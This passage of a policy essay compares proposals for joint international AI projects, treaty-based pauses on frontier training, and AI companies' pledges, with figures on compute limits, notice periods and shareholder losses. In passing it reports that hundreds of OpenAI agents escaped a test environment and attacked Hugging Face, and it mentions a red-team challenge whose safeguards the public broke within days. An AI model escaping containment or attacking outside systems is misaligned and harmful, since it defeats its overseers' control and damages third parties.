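Bostrom responds to a different complaint, that private ownership is less fair than public ownership. An American state project would leave out the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of the world's shares and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else. Both figures are close to the maximum,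 and the first is a rough estimate. The comparison is also of little use for judging a plan like MacAskill's, which sets aside 5% of the equity for countries in proportion to population.

Some critics would accept open investment if governments greatly reduced the early shareholders' stakes or made companies spend their profits on safety. Either change would make the plan fairer but give the companies less reason to agree to it. Compensation for idle data centres involves a similar trade-off, but it would pay companies to stop, whereas Bostrom's plan would protect their profits while they continued.

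### An allied partnership

Belfield also wants to keep the companies' cooperation, but would give governments a larger part. He thinks nationalisation is unlikely because of its cost and the resistance that seizing companies without payment would meet. He proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the companies share the costs and profits of a research project. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries paid different amounts for different levels of access and the United States kept the lead.

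The project would grow in stages. Governments would first order the next generation of chips for a pilot project, then expand it if it went well. Later, chipmakers would sell their newest products first to the project, and perhaps eventually only to it. Companies could still train smaller models, adapt the project's models under licence, and buy its older chips. A company that stayed out would lose its place at the frontier, even though no law would forbid it to compete. This gives companies more reason to accept the offer, but the plan doesn't say how long they could count on their contracts or their share of profits.

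Belfield's plan would give allies less formal power than MacAskill's. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting allies, because any voting system risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He relies on "voice" and "exit", meaning that allies could settle terms before they joined, raise objections later and leave if the response was bad enough.

An ally might not achieve much by leaving, because the computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its security services. It would stop paying for the next cluster but could not take back its share of the last one. Belfield mentions the precedent of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but after the war the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the weapon.

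The staged funding would help prevent a repetition. Belfield expects the members to decide on a new cluster every one or two years, so allies would regularly have money and chips to withhold. In MacAskill's plan, the decisive talks might come only after the United States had stopped needing its allies. Regular decisions are a better guarantee than a distant date while allied supplies still matter, but they too would stop protecting allies if AI ended US dependence on those supplies.

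In Belfield's own judgment, his plan scores highest on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but lowest on feasibility, behind both private and purely American projects. He thinks a joint project with Beijing is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of theft, and would instead offer China reassurance, such as edited safety assessments and perhaps inspections. That might make China less afraid of a surprise, but it would give Beijing no share of the results while the allies continued to deny it the best chips. The plan could win the consent of Washington, its allies and some companies without ending the race with China.

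### A single laboratory on the CERN model

A common model for a project that would include rivals is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries pay for machines that none would build alone. Hausenloy and colleagues take the idea furthest with MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Cloud-computing companies would have to stop any training run above a certain size elsewhere. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal, with a global cap on computing power to support it.

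The MAGIC proposal included a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had already used about 20 times that much to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. MAGIC would therefore have banned companies from repeating the training runs behind models they were already selling. It offers them no compensation, contract or seat. Their researchers could apply to join, but they would work in isolated facilities, could be imprisoned for leaks, and could not take similar jobs afterwards.

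Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. Governments would then be legislating instead of bargaining with companies, which might cost them little in court but would not bring the companies' engineers into a joint project. Belfield notes that the security such a project requires would probably make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Companies facing a ban without payment would also have a strong reason to lobby against it.

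States would do better than companies, because every member would share in the benefits, starting with results such as medical discoveries that the laboratory could give to all of them at little extra cost. This is a strong offer for countries that have no prospect of leading in AI. The United States and China would be giving up a possible lead for an equal claim, so the offer would appeal to them mainly if they feared the technology or each other enough. The proposal includes no transition period in which the leaders would keep extra votes, and no end date for the laboratory's monopoly.

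Critics of the CERN model doubt that it suits AI. Belfield points out that CERN does science with few military uses, so its members have little to steal from each other. Bostrom adds that it would be hard to keep secrets with staff from all over the world, and that a joint laboratory would not stop national programmes unless every capable country also agreed to give them up. That agreement would be hard to reach, and the laboratory could not begin work until the leading states had accepted it.

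MAGIC avoids one weakness of the American-led plans. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the laboratory in a neutral place, such as Singapore, so that neither the United States nor China could take it over simply by sending in the police. But Singapore could not defend the laboratory against either country, and both would still have the engineers and chip supplies at home to start again.

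## Plans for a pause

A leading state gives up less under a pause than in a joint project, because it keeps its models, engineers and data centres at home, but a company gives up more, because it would have to stop building the systems its investors are paying for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the fullest treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit best known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, and they want a halt that could last for decades.

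### What the draft treaty gives Washington and Beijing

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site. Better algorithms can make up for smaller runs, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It restricts the design of more efficient AI chips as well.

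The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's rulings. These vetoes would have no end date. Other signatories could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but only the council would make decisions. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would have to open its code and data to the staff and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

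This gives Washington a weaker position than the 52% of votes it would hold in MacAskill's joint project, since Beijing could block everything. Beijing's position is much better than it would be with a minority of shares.

Surprise inspections need the council's approval by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory and, apparently, a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would have to rely instead on its intelligence services and on the inspectors permanently stationed in declared data centres. As a last resort, the draft lets any party sabotage or bomb facilities that are building superintelligence, though it is hard to imagine one nuclear power doing this to another.

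Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

American companies could also keep selling the models they had trained before the ban, and nobody could lawfully train a much larger one. This amounts to an unwritten guarantee for whoever has the best models when the ban starts.

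The drafters do not expect anyone to sign soon. They outline six stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two heads of state that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, each government would confidentially describe its most powerful systems every year and give notice of large training runs. The two governments would then negotiate limits and try out inspections on each other's chips before the treaty took effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover the research needed to build superintelligence safely, and then building it.

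Each step would give the other side some evidence of good faith before the next, larger concession. Matched steps suit a pause better than they suited the civil wars Walter studied, because neither country disarms. But the stages would take time, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes monitoring harder. Their proposal limits training rather than use because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. If the models in use when the treaty began could contribute substantially, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which is far more intrusive.

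### The missing compensation clause

None of the draft's 15 articles compensates a company or a state for its losses. Only the accompanying notes mention payment. One says the American government could use its power to take property, with appropriate compensation, to move chips into monitored sites. Another suggests that governments might buy chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, or buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them in secret.

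Companies would otherwise keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues expect fear to motivate governments the way compensation does in other agreements. They think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments, and that leaders who understood the risk would find the political will. A government that believed this might well act first and argue about compensation later, as Germany did with its nuclear reactors. But while leaders are still deciding, uncompensated shareholders can lobby against the treaty.

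Compensating the leading AI companies' technical staff would be cheap. The draft would have governments interview researchers who worked on restricted topics and monitor their employment, and it estimates that these companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Its notes mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying all 5,000 people $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year, about a fiftieth of the earlier estimate of the cost of delaying OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits by one year. Some earn far more than that, so the cost could be several times higher, but it would still be worth paying if it kept them from working for a secret project. The payments would resemble what the ANC offered South Africa's officials.

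### Plan A and the enforced tie

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a looser arrangement, called Plan A. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario of an uncontrolled race. *AI 2040* recommends a way to avoid such a race. In its scenario, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

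From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger systems under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Alexander argues that China might accept because it shares American worries about disruption and loss of control, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, a tie is a poor offer to the United States, which is ahead. The scenario does not address this problem because it assumes from the start that America makes only good decisions. Plan A therefore shows what a leading country could agree to if it were already persuaded, but it is weak evidence that a country confident in its lead would agree.

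Even if the United States and China tied in AI, their economies might not stay level. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one growing at 100%. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise by a quarter each year (2.5 ÷ 2), making it about nine times as large after ten years. The plan deals with this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

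The inducement Alexander describes for companies and their shareholders is that they could keep training and selling new models, which the draft treaty forbids above its threshold. But they would lose most of the advantage of being ahead. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan calls for radical transparency and the broad diffusion of AI.

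Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports openness because people could learn which work is frightening and stop doing it. But a leading company's methods are among its most valuable property, and publishing them would help every competitor, so companies behind the leaders would gain from the rule. Shareholders in the leading companies would gain only if the market grew so fast that a smaller share of it was worth more. The forecast of an economy that doubles every year implies such growth but does not guarantee it.

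The scenario also includes a promised "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a person in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 as computing power grows. Paying every American the first dividend would cost about $8.5 trillion, more than the US government now spends in a year. Taxes on AI profits would be an obvious way to fund it, so AI companies' shareholders might pay for the guarantee to everyone else.

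Around 2040, once researchers are sure that some AI systems reliably do what people intend, governments would give those systems control of nuclear weapons and other decisions that could wreck the settlement, while politicians would keep control of everyday policy. The AI systems would in effect be the outside enforcer that civil-war settlements had and that Washington and Beijing lack. Both governments would first have to trust AI, the technology that made the agreement necessary.

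### Objections to Plan A

The most persistent criticism in a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project concerned algorithms. One critic argued that researchers who share ideas freely will probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres would then achieve little. The critic wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. Defenders of the plan answered that it already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the developers' safety claims.

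Another participant argued that secrecy would make the agreement depend on trust again, because if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

Other critics prefer a longer halt. The planners included one, Plan S, which would try to gain more than 25 years, and they say it might be even better than Plan A. They hesitate mainly because they expect any pause to break down eventually. Alexander points to the nuclear limits between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and to the Iran deal, which lasted a much shorter time. If a halt is likely to fail, the signatories should use the time it gives them.

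A critic quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked whether a hidden project might skip ahead by copying the brain's design. The reply was that leaps made with far less computing power than usual have been rare. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the estimate of more than a decade depends on it.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten also worried that AI progress might stall by itself, in which case a slowdown would delay useful inventions for nothing. Alexander thinks that little of the plan would matter in such a world, but it would matter to investors in a company that had given up its lead.

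### Reversibility in place of promises

Both plans are meant to limit how much the governments must trust each other. Each side keeps the means to restart, so a cheater gains only the time before inspectors catch it plus the time its rival needs to resume work. A promise to respect a rival's interests in 2035 matters less if that rival can return to roughly the position it would have held without the deal.

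Scher and colleagues list stronger versions but leave them out of their draft in favour of simpler deterrents. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, as in Bostrom's scheme for a joint project. The parties could also move important data centres to third countries, much as Patell and Guest suggest for escrow.

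Chips that a rival can switch off have an advantage over a fixed sum of money as collateral. They lose much less of their importance as AI improves, because a defector needs them to exploit its breach. As long as a country's AI depends on such chips, the collateral becomes more valuable as the temptation to defect grows.

Hidden chips weaken this protection. Suppose the United States has 75 of every 100 AI chips and China has 25, but the United States has secretly kept back 1.5% of its chips (about 1.1) and China 5% (1.25). While all the chips run, the United States has three times as much computing power. If both sides pull the switches, only the hidden chips keep running, and China is slightly ahead. A kill switch makes the hidden share far more important, and a government that believed it had hidden more than its rival might want to use the switch first.

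Hosting the site in a third country avoids giving a rival that temptation, and even a host too weak to defend the site might have time to wreck the chips. Alexander says Plan A would give other countries data centres on their territory as a reward for joining. These data centres could also serve as collateral if the host physically controlled them.

Being able to reverse the deal protects the follower better than the leader. If the deal collapsed after three years, China could take back its chips and staff, and would keep whatever it had learned from published research and inspections. The United States could also restart, but it could not recover the secrets or the months of lead it had given up. This loss is the strongest argument for giving the leader something at the start.

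### How a pause would end

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Its accompanying paper suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had a consensus on methods and many years of success, and once controls on misuse were strong. It also suggests waiting for a globally monitored development project. The treaty's articles do not make these conditions binding, so Washington or Beijing could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to change them.

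A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would stop a smaller country from joining, building up its industry and then leaving to race. Any member that withdrew would also be in a worse position than before it signed. The United States and China could probably ignore the rule, so it would mainly bind countries without vetoes.

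Finke treats ending the pause as a separate problem. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign a similar limit on training but have no physical means of shutting down each other's data centres. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, so they need to see an acceptable way out, or they may break the agreement.

The hard part is choosing a relaxation condition, which must be met before the agreement's limits are loosened. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. A council of experts could judge that directly, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts and resent the council's power over them. If the condition were a year without AI accidents, someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause one. If the limits were to stay until a global project included a particular state,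 that state could prolong the pause by staying out.

Technical tests can also mislead. In one example from Finke, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

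Finke recommends a five-year pause because nobody can yet write a reliable condition. During the pause, a new organisation would draft the conditions, which would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they knew what limits to set. For AI, the limits would come first because the technology moves much faster.

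### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt facility needs 12. A member that gave notice when construction began could therefore train again by the time the outsider was ready. With a one-year notice period, the outsider might overtake it first.

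The period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could develop frontier AI.

The other members need warning too, and four months is a less comfortable margin for them. Existing data centres keep running under a cap on training, so a member that leaves can exceed the cap without building anything. The following times for training runs of different sizes use the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100.

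| Chips available | 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |

A country with 100,000 well-connected chips could finish a training run a thousand times above the limit within four months of leaving the agreement. A notice period helps its rivals only if they can prepare their own run in the meantime. Countries with similar computing power could do so, but a country with a tenth as many chips would fall behind however much notice it received. Scher and colleagues' 12-month notice period protects the remaining members, while Finke's four months favours the one leaving. Requiring longer notice from the members with the most chips would be a sensible compromise, but those members would refuse it.

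### The renewal vote as a veto

For the first five years, any signatory can keep the limits in place, because loosening them early would need the consent of the others. After that, if an extension needs everyone's agreement, as Finke's proposal seems to intend, a single government can end the pause by refusing to renew it.

This means the pause would have to be renegotiated in the fifth year, on terms that depend on the balance of power at that time. A state that expected to win a race could demand concessions in return for renewing. A majority vote, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would avoid this. Finke mentions an intermediate option, in which only a chosen group of signatories would have to consent. The United States and China would surely insist on belonging to that group, so the change would mainly remove smaller countries' power to end the pause.

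A fixed term is also worth a great deal to investors. Under the assumptions used in the earlier estimate for a one-year pause, delaying all future profits by five years would cost OpenAI and Anthropic 38% of their combined value, or about $1 trillion at September's prices, and a seven-year delay would cost 49%. An indefinite halt would threaten nearly all the value that rests on future models. A believable end date might therefore win more consent from shareholders than any payment a government could afford.

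The more believable the date, the more companies would prepare for it. They could stockpile chips, build data centres, collect data and plan training runs to start on the first permitted day. Finke warns that governments might have to tighten the limits to offset these preparations, and that the renewal date would give companies a common target for lobbying.

Research would add to the pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end could match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. If companies could also use the chips they had saved up, the end of the pause might bring a larger jump in capability than any before it.

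Banning the research would slow this, and the draft treaty also lets its council cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. Finke would raise the limit gradually, so there would be no single date worth preparing for. Investors would recover their profits more slowly, but the government would be less likely to panic and renew the ban.

### Sharing the benefits

Countries that do not lead in AI have less to lose from a pause, and both plans offer them something for joining. In the Scher and colleagues draft, only members may own large AI clusters or import AI chips with a presumption of approval. Outsiders would face export controls, and members could also cut off outsiders' remote access. Members could still use AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. An early stage of the plan would also pool resources so that countries could benefit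 from AI without paying for their own programmes.

This offer is largely self-enforcing because members can withhold chips from a country that cheats. That threat works on countries that buy their chips abroad, but not on the United States, and it works less well on China each year as its chip industry grows.

Chip-making states could keep producing and selling chips under inspection, but they would have to stop research into better AI chips, and the council could cap their output. China would not accept Taiwan as a signatory, so Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and admit inspectors, as it already does under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their proposal would settle Taiwan's legal status under the treaty without promising anything about its security.

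Plan A is more generous. Alexander describes other countries as observers with almost no vote, who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. He adds that their agreement is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI.

That remark explains why the share of wealth is the weakest promise. The money would be due after the United States and China had become far richer and stronger, and the recipients would have no votes to claim it with. The data centres would be a better guarantee for the recipients, provided the centres were in place early and the leaders still needed them to run.

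## What AI companies have offered, accepted and refused

Any plan for a joint project or a pause depends on what AI companies would accept, and their past conduct is better evidence of that than what they say about hypothetical treaties. They have offered several times to give up a lead over rivals or a share of their wealth. They later dropped or rewrote most of the older promises, and nearly all the recent ones depend on competitors or governments also acting.

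### Promises that did not last

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI asked for nothing in return for its promise to step aside, and it had little to lose, since it did not yet sell anything. It would also decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and no rival could sue it for refusing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the promise in 2023, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns meant to weaken the incentive to take catastrophic risks. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against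 profit. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise, although the company left the old charter on its website.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, was a promise that a court could enforce. Under the original 2019 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts must verify any such claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

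In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft royalties through 2030.

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is a rare commercial trial of a sunset clause tied to an AI milestone. Despite their ample legal resources, the companies first left the decision on whether the milestone had been reached to a panel, then six months later replaced the milestone with calendar dates. The dates are certain, but if OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft will have a licence to use it, which the original clause was meant to prevent. If the terms of a joint project expired a fixed time after AGI, governments would face the same dispute over the definition, with no court to settle it.

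Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A rewritten policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues behaves in much the same way, taking as many safety precautions as its lead allows and no more.

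By June the company was offering to slow down if every rival did the same. A sceptical blogger called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* repeated the phrase. The criticism is probably too harsh, since a government could make all the companies comply, but it is fair if no government does.

### Shares for the public

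In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the leading AI companies each give up 5% of their shares for the public's benefit. The money would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, which relays a Financial Times report, the offer depended on Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta giving a similar stake. Congress would also have to approve.

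President Trump had told reporters in June that he would soon gather "the top 12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. According to Mint, a source told Reuters that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake, though Anthropic had mentioned wealth funds and capital accounts in a policy paper that month. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and proposed public ownership of about half.

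At OpenAI's September valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each American. The stake might pay out nothing for years. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expected AI companies to pay no ordinary dividends for a very long time, because they spend what they earn.

The companies would give these shares to the public, the reverse of a transition guarantee. The offer would not secure consent to international control, because the reported terms don't limit development and a stake for Americans gives Beijing no reason to agree to anything. The companies might get political protection in return for the shares. Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, but stopped after his administration took 10% of the chipmaker in 2025, and he has since boasted about how much the stake has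 gained. Altman's idea became public while Washington was holding up new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had an obvious reason to want the government as a part-owner.

A public stake could make a pause harder to agree on. By the earlier estimate, delaying all future profits by five years would reduce OpenAI's value by 38%, so the holder of that $70 billion stake would lose about $27 billion. The Treasury could easily bear this loss, but if the shares sat in millions of family accounts, a president who signed a pause would be cutting voters' savings. Bostrom wants influential Americans to own shares in an AI company so that they will oppose its seizure, and owning shares would give voters the same reason to oppose a treaty.

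Anthropic made its own pledge on 18 October, committing 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval, as Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The fund could make donations, pay particular groups directly, or help workers displaced by AI. The board could choose to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. Anthropic put the total at roughly 20% of its shares, including the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

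The fund's structure matters more than the 5% stake Anthropic would commit to it. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which would therefore keep control of the shares. They could not serve as collateral, because no government could take them if Anthropic broke a promise, and the public would have no claim to a payment. Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic can expect to gain goodwill from the commitment, which came a month before it sold shares on the stock market.

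### The turn to pacing

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter under the slogan "pacing the frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase and the aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

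The only promise Anthropic made regardless of what others did was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own staff have. They would get desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. This access lets others verify restraint but does not commit Anthropic to it.

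Amodei attached conditions to the slowdown. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, for which he wanted government support and a narrow antitrust waiver. Democracies would then try to negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compared such a limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles.

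Above all, he wrote, the democracies could not slow down by more than their lead over China, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. These terms apply Anthropic's February policy to a country instead of a company.

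They may also leave too little time. Amodei thought an extra year or two, if companies used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, his limit on slowing rules out a delay that long unless China slows too or export controls widen the lead.

Amodei's rivals answered the same day. Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction and said the details needed work. None of the three rejected the proposal or accepted a limit on pace.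 David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

### Permission to coordinate

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a deal among competitors to slow down could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research would protect such a deal only partially. A 2014 government statement reassures companies that share information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

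By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. A Justice Department official offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

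By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. He was probably right about those talks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Bloomberg understood them to concern cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow development. But a company would want legal protection before agreeing with its two main rivals to slow down. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would not provide this, because it covers only the sharing of information about threats such as loss of control and Chinese data theft.

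The president might be able to supply that cover through Section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

The companies have moved faster on building an institution. In July Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but passing the review could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Hassabis also said the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*.

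The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month it was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and were now planning their own.

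Industry seats on a board like the one Hassabis described would be the closest thing to a guaranteed role that these companies have sought. The role would be modest, since the independent experts could outvote the companies, but it would have no end date and the companies would still own their models. The plan has no way to make Chinese developers submit their models.

### Altman's three endgames

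In October, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the development of superintelligence could end in three ways. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* repeats the account from The Information, which cited unnamed sources.

He favoured having a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the leading laboratories and audit their models before release. The "Demis plan", named after Hassabis, would merge the laboratories' research into a single international consortium modelled on CERN, which would supply its models to member countries. In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer would build self-improving AI, become economically dominant and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Altman called that outcome terrible. He had written in April that the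 only solution to AGI's "ring of power" was for no one to have the ring.

His preference is informative because he apparently meant it for employees, not Congress. Inspection would leave OpenAI in business, while a consortium would absorb it. He also told the staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. A company can consistently want everyone inspected and still race until that happens, but both positions are hard to reconcile with the 2018 promise to stop competing and help somebody else.

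### What Anthropic did alone

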